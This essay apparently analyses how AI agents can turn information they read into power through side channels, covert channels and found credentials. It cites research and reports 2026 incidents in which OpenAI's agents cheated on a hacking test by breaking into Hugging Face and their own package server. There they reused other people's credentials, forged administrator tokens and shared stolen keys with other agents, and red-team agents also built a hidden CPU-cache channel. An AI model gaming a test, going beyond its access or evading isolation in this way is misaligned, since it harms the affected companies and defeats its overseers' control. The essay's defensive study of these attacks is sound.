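The strongest objection is that the people in the tests may have been easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. People who link their Hacker News account to their LinkedIn page probably mention more about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous. Two halves of one person's Reddit history are also more alike than that person's public and secret accounts would be. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The models may also have memorized some of these posts in training. The researchers reply that the models did better with more time to reason, which memory alone wouldn't explain, and that memorized posts would threaten privacy anyway.

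### Where inference goes wrong

Lermen and colleagues expect recall to be lower for ordinary accounts, but they argue that wrong guesses should be no more common. Even if they are right, precision would fall. If the agent could identify only 10% of a more careful group of 338 users and still named 25 people wrongly, it would have 34 correct names but could not tell which ones they were.

False matches become a much bigger problem when most of the people under investigation aren't in the pool at all. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula. Let π be the share of writers who have a match in the pool. Let R be the recall, M the share of those writers whom the system matches to the wrong account, and F the share of writers *without* a match for whom it offers a name anyway. Then

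precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F).

A system might find half of the writers who have a match (R = 0.5), never confuse them with anyone else (M = 0), and offer a name for only 1% of the writers who have no match (F = 0.01). Every name it offered would be right if all the writers had a match, but only about a third would be right if one writer in a hundred had one.

Lermen and colleagues report that their system does much better than this. They estimate that it could keep 90% precision and 9% recall by accepting only the most confident matches, even if just one writer in 10,000 had a match. The system may be that good, but they tested it on only about 5,000 writers without a match, which is too few to establish it. A single false name among those 5,000 would have pushed the estimated precision far below 90%, so the estimate must rest on having seen none. The true rate of false names could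 still be as high as about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the names would be right.

The harm from a wrong name also depends on how someone uses it. An advertiser loses little by sending an advertisement to the wrong person. If a government arrested people on a 90% match, one in ten of those arrested would be the wrong person, and they might find it hard to prove they hadn't written the text.

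Old information causes a different kind of mistake. The calculation of Maria's salary assumes that nothing changed between the two totals. If one of the other nine got a raise of 2,000 between the first question and the second, the result is 53,000, and the error can't be detected from the totals alone. Similarly, a username in a settings file may belong to someone who left last year. Lermen and colleagues' test with a one-year gap suggests that people's interests and habits are stable enough for somewhat old information about them to remain useful, but job titles and passwords often aren't.

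Defenders can also plant false facts. AISI's dummy keys and generic names were a modest attempt at this, but they failed to hide its identity because the agent found AISI's real name in a certificate. A decoy has to agree with everything else the agent can read, which is difficult in a system that real people use. It is easier to plant something the agent can't check by reading. The software company could put a fake password in the shared folder and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. An agent that only reads the password can't tell whether it is real, and trying it would set off the alarm.

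## Side channels: learning what was never shown

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as timing or message size, from which an observer can infer protected data. Suppose a login page takes slightly longer to reject a password when the first letter is right. Anyone who can time the responses precisely enough can then learn the first letter, although the page never displays it. Aggregation, by contrast, starts from facts that somebody chose to release, such as salary totals or Hacker News comments.

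Unlike a covert channel, a side channel needs no cooperating sender. The package cache in OpenAI's tests was a side channel while it revealed only other agents' ordinary requests, and it became a covert channel once agents left messages there.

### From secret keys to whole processors

Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a computer takes to use them. The security of these systems rests on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve, but the attacker did not have to solve them, because the running time depended on the key. Attacking a vulnerable system took little computing power, and often the attacker only had to know which encrypted messages the computer was processing.

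Processors leak information in a similar way. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. *Spectre Attacks* (2018), by Kocher and several colleagues, showed that an attacker can cause wrong predictions that make the processor handle another program's secrets. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data, and the attacker can detect them by timing memory accesses. The researchers read the entire memory of a test program this way. They also got the attack to work from JavaScript, the language of web pages, despite the browser's sandbox.

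The access rules on these machines were correct, and the operating system enforced them. An administrator who checked every permission would have found nothing wrong, because the leak came from the hardware that the rules relied on.

Researchers are still finding new versions. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports one that the research group VUSec disclosed in September 2026. It targets software in web browsers and elsewhere that translates programs into machine instructions while they run. *18 минут и пароль root у хакеров* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes another attack that reads secrets at 5.47 bytes per second and obtained an administrator's password in about 18 minutes. Although this is extremely slow compared with a network, a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so reading one would take about six seconds.

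### How to measure a leak

Some leakage is unavoidable. A login page has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules out one possible password. It therefore helps to know how much an observation reveals. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) proposes measuring this by how much the observation improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret on the first try.

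Smith calls that chance the vulnerability of the secret. Before any observation, the best strategy is to guess the likeliest value, so the vulnerability of a secret X is

V(X) = the largest probability that X gives to any single value.

After observing some outcome Y, the attacker guesses the value that is now likeliest. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the new vulnerability, V(X | Y). The min-entropy leakage, in bits, is

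leakage = log₂ V(X | Y) − log₂ V(X).

Each bit of leakage doubles the chance of a correct first guess.

Suppose a secret code has 1,024 equally likely values, so a blind guess succeeds one time in 1,024. An observer times a program that processes the code and can tell eight different durations apart. If any given code always takes the same time, the durations sort the possible codes into eight groups, and the observer learns which group contains the secret one. The secret code is in a group of n codes with probability n/1,024, and a guess within that group is right with probability 1/n, so each group adds 1/1,024 to the chance of success, whatever its size. With eight groups, the chance is 8/1,024, or 1/128, so the observation leaks 3 of the code's 10 bits.

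An observation with eight outcomes can't leak more than this about such a secret. If noise sometimes makes a code produce the wrong duration, the observer's chance of guessing correctly falls below 1/128.

Many researchers had instead been using Claude Shannon's measure of information, which averages over all possible outcomes. Smith objected that an average can hide a serious risk. For example, two faulty programs might each leak information about a 128-bit key. The first reveals the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, as they are for one key in eight, and otherwise reveals only that they aren't. The second always reveals the last 17 bits. By Shannon's measure, the first program leaks about 16 bits and the second leaks 17, so the second looks slightly worse. But an attacker has at least a one-in-eight chance of guessing the key with the first program and only one chance in 2¹¹¹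 with the second. Min-entropy leakage is about 125 bits for the first program and 17 for the second, which matches the danger much better.

This measure is still a single number, and programs with the same leakage can pose different risks. A program that always reveals all but the last three bits of the key leaks 125 bits, the same as the program that occasionally reveals the whole key. Smith points out that the first program is clearly worse if the attacker may guess several times, since eight guesses are enough. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the second might be worse, because the attacker can wait until the key is certain. An agent that can wait like this would also avoid the alarm on the software company's fake password, which would catch an agent that has to guess.

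### Why repeated observations matter

The limit of 3 bits applies to a single observation. If the observer can measure a second property of the code, also with eight possible outcomes, there are up to 64 combinations of outcomes, and the chance of guessing the code correctly can rise to 1/16. A third such measurement can raise it to 1/2, and a fourth can identify the code.

How quickly an observer learns a secret depends on what each observation tests. Smith compares two tests, one that checks whether the secret equals a guess and one that checks whether it is larger. Under the definition, either test leaks 1 bit about a secret with equally likely values. But ten equality checks can split the 1,024 codes into only 11 groups, which leaves the observer with about a 1% chance of guessing right, while ten well-chosen size comparisons always find the code. A security team that approved each observation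 separately because it leaked just 1 bit would miss this difference. The databases in the tracker attacks had a similar weakness, since their rules did not block a dangerous series of permitted questions.

An agent can extract a secret from a noisy measurement by repeating it and averaging the results. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. If the secret changes a response time by 1 millisecond while other activity changes it by about 10, one measurement reveals almost nothing. The average of 10,000 measurements is off by about 0.1 milliseconds, so the 1-millisecond difference is clear.

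### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

AI services also have side channels. Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole text. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not their length, because it only adds a fixed amount to the size. Anyone who can see the traffic therefore sees the size of each piece and the delays between them.

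In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether this is enough to identify a conversation's topic. They considered an observer who can record encrypted traffic but can't decrypt or change it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. An AI agent that monitors a company's network with read-only access could be in the same position.

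The researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and wrote 100 versions of a question about it. They asked each of 28 models every version 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. They held back 20 versions for testing. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the software scored above 97% for 17 of the models. It scored 71% for the least exposed model, one of Amazon's.

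Real traffic would contain far fewer conversations about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 20% of these conversations with 100% precision.

That projection is weaker than it looks, for the same reason as Lermen and colleagues' estimate for rare matches. For several models, precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among the roughly 2,340 unrelated test questions would produce that drop. Even with no false alarms, a test of that size can't rule out a precision below 2%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively. They also note that real networks are noisier than their test, although an observer could do better with longer conversations,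 more training data or repeated observation of the same person.

These results predate the fixes. McDonald and Bar Or told the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of an answer. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, because the delays and the overall size of the answer still carry information. McDonald and Bar Or still think the attack is probably no longer practical with current techniques against services that have this protection.

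Sending several words at once or mixing in fake messages also helps, but neither removed the leak, and the fake messages typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending pieces of equal size at a constant rate would protect users much better, but like other forms of Lampson's masking, it requires the service to send useless data and delay useful data.

Sizes and delays can also reveal information about a chatbot's answers. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work that reconstructed plausible versions of answers from the lengths of words and word fragments. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects three papers on such leaks, including one on techniques that make models faster. The speed-up from these techniques depends on the text, so the timing of an encrypted answer reveals something about its content.

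### Timing a shared prompt cache

Another leak requires no access to anyone's traffic. When many prompts begin with the same text, a service can save work by processing that text once and caching the result. The next prompt with the same beginning then gets a faster response. If all customers share the cache, one customer can learn from a fast response that somebody else recently sent a prompt with that beginning.

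In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. For each service, they compared 250 response times for prompts that might be in the cache with 250 for random new prompts. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, including OpenAI, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model. The average precision of using response times to tell cached prompts from new ones ranged from 0.70 at one provider to 1.00, a perfect score, at another.

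The audit shows that these services leaked information, but not that anyone could easily read a stranger's prompts. Gu and colleagues used prompts of 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) and, in the tests for sharing, gave both prompts in each pair the same first 95%. A customer trying to read someone else's prompt would first have to guess how it begins, which is hard for a private letter but easier for a standard form with one name filled in.

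Gu and colleagues also used the timings to infer the general design of an OpenAI embedding model, which OpenAI had not published, without seeing any of its code. Embedding models turn text into numbers so that software can compare passages. The timings showed that when two texts began the same way, the model reused its work on the shared beginning, which is possible only if it processes text strictly from left to right.

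Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as documenting their policies better or no longer sharing caches between organizations. Giving each user a separate cache would remove this risk. Sharing within an organization leaves a slight risk, and Gu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive whose prompts contain business data that other employees shouldn't see. An AI agent that uses the organization's account might share that cache.

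### What AI agents have done with side channels

In all of these studies, people carried out the attack. There is little public evidence about AI agents exploiting side channels, and almost all of it comes from research projects that set out to build agents that could do this or told them what to do.

The most substantial study is *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Any iPhone app can get certain statistics about the whole phone from the operating system without asking the user's permission. The researchers assumed that a user had installed a harmless-looking app, such as an audio player, that quietly collected these statistics. They then used language models to search for statistics that would reveal what the user was doing in other apps. Because language models sometimes invent things, the researchers tested every suggestion with separate checks.

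The search found 39 previously unreported sources of leakage. Using the system's measurements, the researchers could tell which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 96.7%. Without any of the sources known from earlier research, accuracy was still 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites. Most of the tests used old versions of the iPhone's software, but a smaller test on a recent version, iOS 26.4.2, gave 82.0% for apps and 96.5% for websites. Xu and colleagues reported their findings to Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still examining them when they wrote the paper.

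Attacks on processors are harder to automate. Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026), in *uGen*, asked language models to write working demonstrations of known attacks, including Spectre. A demonstration succeeded if it recovered at least half of a planted secret. In one comparison, a single agent with measuring tools failed in all ten attempts. It often put an essential step in the wrong place, then blamed the failure on noise or the processor's defences. A system of several agents, given expert notes on the mistakes models tend to make, succeeded in seven out of ten. The highest success rate for Spectre was 100%, with Claude Sonnet 4, and one successful demonstration cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may need less help. *ProcReverser* (November 2026) applies a team of agents to the related job of working out a processor's internal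 behaviour through external experiments.

None of this involved stealing anyone's real secrets. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a post by the chip technology supplier Arteris, notes that neither Anthropic's Mythos nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced a new processor side channel like Spectre. Selected partners were using both models to find software flaws. The post covers only what the companies had disclosed about that generation of models.

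The nearest thing to an attack by frontier models is a test that OpenAI described in October 2026. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company used its strongest models to probe the isolation around its training systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in separate virtual machines, with no network link or shared files, communicated through the cache of the processor they shared. OpenAI had asked them to try. This was a covert channel, which is easier to use than a side channel because the sender is signalling deliberately and can repeat the signal as often as the receiver needs, unlike a program that leaks a key by accident. Still, the receiving agent had to detect very small differences in timing, which a side-channel attack on a processor also requires.

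Outside research, there appears to be no public report of an agent stealing a secret through a side channel. The evidence that agents use exposed credentials is much stronger, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes them doing so in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Noise, patience and cost

Side channels are arguably a minor route to power for an AI agent. They are noisy, and the attacks on processors depend on details that differ from one chip to the next. Dipta and colleagues found that a timing threshold suited to one family of processors always failed on another, where the right value was almost ten times smaller. Many read-only agents can't make such measurements. The software company's reviewing agent, for example, can only open files and write a report, and every file it opens passes through other software, which adds delays far longer than the timing differences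 the agent would need to detect. An agent that finds a password in a configuration file also has no reason to spend days measuring a processor.

Much of the difficulty of side-channel analysis is arguably the cost of skilled labour, which automation reduces. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in computer security, argues that these agents lower both the expertise and the expense that the analysis requires. Checking hundreds of system statistics for faint patterns would be tedious for a person, but Xu and colleagues' software did it and found leaks that years of manual research had missed. Noise is also less of an obstacle to a program that can repeat a measurement 10,000 times. These advantages matter most for agents that can run their own code, as coding agents usually can, because they can measure time much more finely than agents that only open files.

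The reply is convincing about labour, but automation doesn't reduce the number of measurements an attack needs. Defenders can raise that number by adding noise. If they make the noise ten times larger, an attacker needs a hundred times as many measurements for the same precision. A service can also limit how many requests each user makes. Apple has tried related measures by updating some of the iPhone's statistics less often and making them less precise. The results on iOS 26.4.2 suggest this hasn't been enough, partly because an app can combine many weak signals.

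A slow leak of a password or key is also less dangerous if the secret is replaced often. At one bit an hour, a 256-bit key would leak completely in about 11 days. If the company replaced the key every day, the attacker would learn at most 24 bits of each key, which is far too little to guess the rest. This defense doesn't work for secrets that can't be replaced, such as the company's plan for layoffs or an illness that an employee has asked a chatbot about.

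## Credentials: information that works as permission

An agent that reads a database password also gains a way to act, because the database lets in anyone who supplies the right password. An agent that reads about a company's planned layoffs still has to find some use for the information.

### Possession as proof

Many online services issue access tokens, which are strings of characters that let a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets the standard for bearer tokens, which give the same access to anyone who holds them, without further proof. The service checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the request, but not how the holder got it. A request from an agent that found the token in an old log can therefore look identical to one from the program that was meant to have it.

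On SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026), McDaniel defines a secret as anything that people can write as plain text and that grants access when used. Tokens, passwords and the private keys behind websites' security certificates all fit this definition. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* points out that asking for a second proof at login, such as a code from a phone, protects only the login itself. Afterwards the service issues a session token, and anyone who has that token can skip the login.

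Reading a bearer secret doesn't change what the company has permitted the agent to do, but it can greatly extend the agent's authority. How much depends on whether the agent can reach a system that accepts the secret. An agent with network access could try a password it finds in a configuration file. The software company's reviewing agent can't, but it might quote the password in its report as an example of bad practice, which would reveal it to every engineer who receives the report.

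### Finding, recognising, testing and using

An agent goes through up to four steps between opening a file and exercising somebody else's access.

| Step | What the agent does | Reading or acting |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Opens a file, log or message that contains a credential | Reading |
| Recognising | Works out that the text is a credential and what it probably opens | Thinking about what it has read |
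| Testing | Presents the credential to a system to see whether it works | Acting, with one exception |
| Using | Reads, changes or runs something with the access it has gained | Acting |

Credentials are often easy to recognise because many services give their keys a distinctive format. The fullest public survey of leaked credentials is *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding them. In 2025, 55% of the credentials GitGuardian found matched the format of a particular service. Its software identified the others by how random the text looked and what surrounded it.

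An agent that tests a key is already acting, though it might regard the test as just gathering information, because it can only find out whether the key still works by trying to log in as somebody else. Even a refusal can tell the agent something useful. Under Jones and Hardt's standard, a service can reply that a token has expired or that it is too limited for the request. In the second case, the reply may also name the permission the request needs.

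The exception is a private key whose public counterpart anyone can look up. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public logs of websites' security certificates. They found that 4.5% of the keys belonged to trusted certificates, and estimated that such leaks compromise more than 4,000 certificates a year. An agent with a copy of the logs could make the same comparison by reading alone, without contacting the websites, so it could identify good keys before doing anything visible.

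Testing passwords can also be part of an agent's job. If the software company asks its agent which passwords in the shared folder still work, the agent has permission to try them. That permission doesn't cover looking around inside the database, even though a working password would let the agent do so.

### How many working credentials are lying around

GitGuardian counted 28.6 million new secrets in code published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, 64% still worked when it retested them in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. At that rate, it would take more than seven years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working. Owners often know they should replace a leaked key, but they have copied it into so many programs that replacing it might break something.

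An agent inside a company is more likely to encounter private code, where secrets are more common. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and suggests that developers are less careful when they don't expect outsiders to look. In 28% of the incidents it recorded, the secret appeared only outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where employees paste passwords while fixing something in a hurry. A company might let an AI assistant search these tools too.

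The best evidence about individual machines comes from a criminal campaign called Shai-Hulud 2, which used malicious software packages to collect credentials from 6,943 machines. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in the stolen data. At least 3,760 still worked, or about one for every two machines. Each working secret appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have done little good.

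GitGuardian has a commercial interest in large numbers. It also added 105 new detectors in 2025, so better detection may account for some of the growth. The full report is inconsistent in places. Its text says that about 30% of the Shai-Hulud machines held more than ten secrets, but the counts in its chart give 44%.

The 64% also covers only secrets that worked in the first place, so it isn't the chance that a secret in a file works. In three of its samples (the Shai-Hulud machines, settings files for AI tools, and company servers left open to the internet), GitGuardian confirmed that between 9% and 13% of the secrets worked. The true share is probably higher, because GitGuardian can't test many kinds of secret. An agent that searches a company's files should still expect most of the apparent secrets it finds not to work.

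Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes an annual study of data breaches that offers an independent check. The study pools cases from police forces, firms that investigate breaches and other contributors, and its latest edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). For the first time in the study's 19 editions, attackers most often got in through software flaws, not with stolen credentials. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* puts the shares at 31% for software flaws and 13% for stolen credentials.

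The 13% covers only the first step of an attack. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites another figure from the same study: attackers misused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. In about a quarter of all breaches, the attackers got in some other way and used credentials once they were inside. A read-only agent has already been let in. However, Verizon's categories include passwords that attackers guessed or tricked people into revealing, so credentials left in readable files must account for only part of the 39%.

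### Viewer roles that reveal secrets

An administrator who wants an agent to read data without changing anything will probably give it a ready-made role with a name like "viewer" or "read-only". Whether that role lets the agent read credentials depends on details that are easy to miss.

Kubernetes, the system for running programs across many machines, stores passwords, tokens and keys in objects called Secrets. An administrator can let a user "get" a particular Secret, "list" all of them or "watch" them for changes. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that listing Secrets returns their contents, not just their names as a list of files normally would, and that watching them reveals the contents too. The US military's security guide for Kubernetes tells inspectors to report any account that has any of these three rights without a documented reason, according to STIG-A-View's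 *Kubernetes must limit Secret access on a need-to-know basis*.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers two access policies with similar names. ReadOnlyAccess lets a user view every kind of resource in an account, and AWS warns that this includes the data in its storage services. ViewOnlyAccess lets a user see lists of resources and basic facts about them, but not open their contents.

AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* policy lets users list and describe the credentials in Secrets Manager, AWS's credential vault, but not retrieve the secret values. They can still read a password if someone has saved it in a settings file in ordinary storage, and GitGuardian's data suggests that many passwords are stored this way.

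ViewOnlyAccess would be enough for an agent that keeps an inventory of a company's servers. An agent that has to explain why a program crashed probably needs to read logs and settings, which is where stray credentials tend to be. AWS says its ready-made policies don't grant least privilege and recommends that customers write their own, though it acknowledges that this takes time and expertise.

### Keys that are harder to classify

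An expired key gives no access, so an agent that reads one has gained only information, such as the name of an account. But services often issue a second token, called a refresh token, that a program can exchange for a new access token, so the first token's expiry hardly matters to an agent that finds both. A key can also keep working after it is hidden. GitGuardian found credentials on servers that their owners later closed to the public, and several still worked afterwards.

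What about a key that only allows reading? It seems to leave the agent as harmless as before, with more to read. The trouble is that the new material may contain further keys. Let R₀ be everything the agent may read at the start, and let K(R) be everything that the working keys in a collection R open for reading. If the agent uses each key that it finds, its reading grows by the rule

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ K(Rₙ)

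until a round adds nothing new. Suppose the shared folder holds a read-only key to the company's backups, and an old backup holds the password that engineers use to release new software. The agent can then change the software, although the first key allowed no changes at all. GitGuardian compares such chains to Russian dolls. To find the limit of the agent's authority, the company has to follow the chain to its end and check whether any key along the way allows writing. An agent that never presents a key it wasn't given stays at R₀, however many keys it reads.

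Sometimes the user has left a key for the agent on purpose. Many developers connect their agents to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and GitGuardian criticizes popular setup guides for telling them to put keys directly into the settings file. It found 24,008 such keys in files that people had published on GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked. An agent that uses one of these keys for the tool it belongs to is doing what the user wanted. But Ji and colleagues' definition of escalation covers the details of each call, so using the same key can be legitimate in one call and an escalation in the next. An agent with a database key for running tests would be escalating if it used the key to look up a customer's address, even though the database would accept the key for both.

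It is less clear what an agent should do with a key that the user may not have meant for it, such as one in a file of general notes on releasing software. A cautious agent would ask the user. Being able to read the key is weak evidence of permission to use it, because people often leave keys in files by accident.

A service can also tie a token to one device by binding it to a private key stored there, as Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. With every request, the device must send a new signature made with that key. The signature covers the token, the address of the request and the time, so it can't authorize a different request. If the device never releases the private key, an agent that reads the token in a log can't use it.

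That protection depends on where the agent runs. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop malicious code inside the legitimate program from having the device sign its requests. A coding agent on a developer's laptop might be able to do the same. It could also prepare signatures in advance for use elsewhere, unless the service requires each signature to include an unpredictable value that the service has just supplied. Binding also fails if the private key is in an ordinary file beside the token, since the agent can then read both.

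The most dangerous credential an agent can find is a signing key, which a service uses to mark tokens as genuine. An agent that reads one can create its own tokens for any user, with any expiry date that the service will accept. It creates them by calculation, without contacting anyone, so the company sees no failed logins. Cancelling the forged tokens one at a time doesn't stop the agent, because it can make more. The company has to replace the signing key, which also invalidates every legitimate user's tokens.

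The right to request new credentials is a milder version of the same problem. According to the Kubernetes documentation, users who can request tokens for existing service accounts, or who can both request and approve login certificates, may gain far more access than an administrator intended. The certificates can carry the names of Kubernetes's own components. But these requests go through Kubernetes, so an administrator can refuse them or withdraw the right to make them.

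### Breaking the link and shortening it

The most common advice is to limit what each credential can do and how long it lasts. Jones and Hardt recommend tokens that work with only one service, or a short list of services, and that expire within an hour. An agent that reads such a token can still act with it, but only on those services and only until it expires.

A token that lasts an hour will have expired by the time a person reads the agent's report the next morning, but the agent can try it seconds after finding it. Something also has to issue a new token every hour, and if the agent can read the credential used for this, the short lifetime doesn't stop it.

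Few companies have fully adopted even a system that grants powerful access when someone needs it and withdraws it afterwards. O'Reilly cites a survey by CyberArk, a security vendor, in which only 1% of 500 American practitioners had done so. In a survey by another vendor, Delinea, 59% of organizations said they had no workable alternative to permanent access. Vendors run these surveys partly to create demand for their products, but the results are consistent with GitGuardian's finding that old keys keep working for years.

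Binding a token to a device prevents an agent that can only read from using the token, provided the agent cannot read the private key. Adoption is uneven. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that the social network Bluesky requires such tokens, while the Model Context Protocol only recommends them.

A broker keeps the credential out of everything the agent can read. The agent sends the broker a request without a credential. If the request is allowed, the broker adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the result. The agent can't use the credential elsewhere or put it in a report, but it can still do anything the broker allows. AISI's proxy for OpenClaw was a broker of this kind, and the agent still got the list of AISI's models through it.

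This exposes brokers to an old weakness called the confused deputy, in which a program with few permissions gets a more privileged program to act for it. Ji and colleagues show that this can also happen between AI agents. If an attacker plants instructions in a document and the agent passes them on as a request, a broker that checks only which agent is asking will carry them out. To prevent this, the broker has to judge whether the request makes sense for the task, which is much harder than checking a key.

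A broker also gathers many secrets in one place. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a company that hosts tools for AI agents. The flaw exposed a single token with far too much access. An attacker could have used it to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and obtain keys belonging to thousands of customers.

Decoy credentials, like the fake password in the shared folder, set off an alarm when someone tries them, but they don't stop anyone who reads a real password from using it. Suppose the software company hides d fake passwords among g working ones. If an agent tries them in random order, the chance that it sets off the alarm before it finds a working password is d/(d + g), or 75% with three decoys and one real password. The alarm goes off no matter who tries the decoy, so it also catches an engineer or a thief who got the password from the agent's report.

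In the other 25% of cases, the agent is inside the database before anyone knows. A decoy also can't catch an agthat reads passwords without trying them, and it will raise a false alarm about an honest agent assigned to check which passwords still work. The company could tell that agent which entries are fake, but if it writes the list down, it must keep it where no other agent can read it.

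## What agents have done with the access they found

In 2026, AI agents used credentials nobody had given them to get into real companies' systems. Most of these agents were taking tests of their hacking skills, but a few were doing ordinary work. The companies that ran the agents, and some of the victims, have published enough detail to distinguish what the agents read from what they had to change or run.

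### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running. OpenAI found that agents in several runs had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. The agents began by attacking OpenAI's own systems, exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the internet.

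OpenAI's agents had used strangers' credentials before. In May, an agent in a training run used an already public user token to search Hugging Face for a missing file. Later that month, agents in another run found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the site.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that the accounts had permission to publish on the site, then copied the credentials to the message board so that agents in other runs could use them. Over the next three days, agents gained much more access. The table lists the main points at which something they read gave them new access.

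| What the agents read | What it opened | What they also had to write or run |
|---|---|---|
| 14 user credentials in a public dataset | The users' accounts, with permission to publish | Nothing, apart from logging in to test the credentials |
| Secrets on a machine that processes datasets | Credentials for Hugging Face's production systems | An agent first published a dataset that made the machine reveal its own files |
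| Temporary credentials belonging to one such machine | Information about that machine only; the system denied wider requests | An agent first ran its own code on the machine |
| A connector secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters | A list of about 54 destinations, and an inventory of a cluster | An agent first took control of a machine, then used its token to request the secret |
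| A key to the company's private network | Source code that the network's rules had protected | Agents first took control of machines, then connected an outside computer to the network |
| Material for signing access tokens | A private file of 731 MB | An agent forged a token |

The theft of secrets from a Hugging Face machine is the hardest step to classify. Hugging Face's machines process the datasets that users upload. An agent published a dataset that caused one of these machines to open its own files and return the contents, which included production credentials. The agent ran no commands on the machine and had no permission to read the files, but the machine acted as a confused deputy by using its own permissions to read them for the agent. The credentials were on the message board within half an hour. An agent that could only read Hugging Face's site could not have stolen them this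 way, because it could not have published the dataset.

About eleven hours later, agents ran their first command on one of these machines. The difference between reading and writing then mattered much less, because a program that can run commands can usually do both. Shortly before midnight on July 11, an agent used a machine's own token to read the connector secret. With the secret, it could list about 54 destinations and had what OpenAI calls "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to a cluster, a group of machines managed by Kubernetes. Taking this inventory changed nothing at Hugging Face, but it was valuable reconnaissance. Early the next morning, agents in other runs were creating programs on connected clusters, at least one of which had full access to its host machine. The agents had gone from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters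 in less than 13 hours.

One set of credentials followed the principle of least privilege. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials from a machine of the same kind, but they let it read only about that machine and the programs assigned to it. When the agent requested broader lists and Kubernetes Secrets, the system denied access. The connector secret, by contrast, exposed dozens of destinations. The limits on the temporary credentials didn't protect Hugging Face, because other agents had found credentials with broader access.

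Some agents benefited from the break-in without taking part. One took a production credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Another read four files of results that other agents had left in a public dataset, and never contacted the machines that the results came from. A single intruder can therefore give information to many agents that only read what it leaves behind.

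By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also changed a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, although nobody merged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company published it on July 16, before knowing whose agents were responsible. It had used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It ran the model on its own machines, partly because commercial models had refused to process the attack data. This also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

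Credentials later helped identify the attackers. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

### A signing key in a readable cache

OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI. On July 13, agents running code inside the package server read the server's key for signing administrator tokens and used it to forge a token that the server accepted.

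Agents in a separate test, running a different internal model, regained administrator access on July 19. Earlier agents had left signing-key material in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. They had also left the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The later agents decrypted the key and created a new administrator token, which the server accepted. They didn't need to repeat the original attack or find a program that earlier agents had left running.

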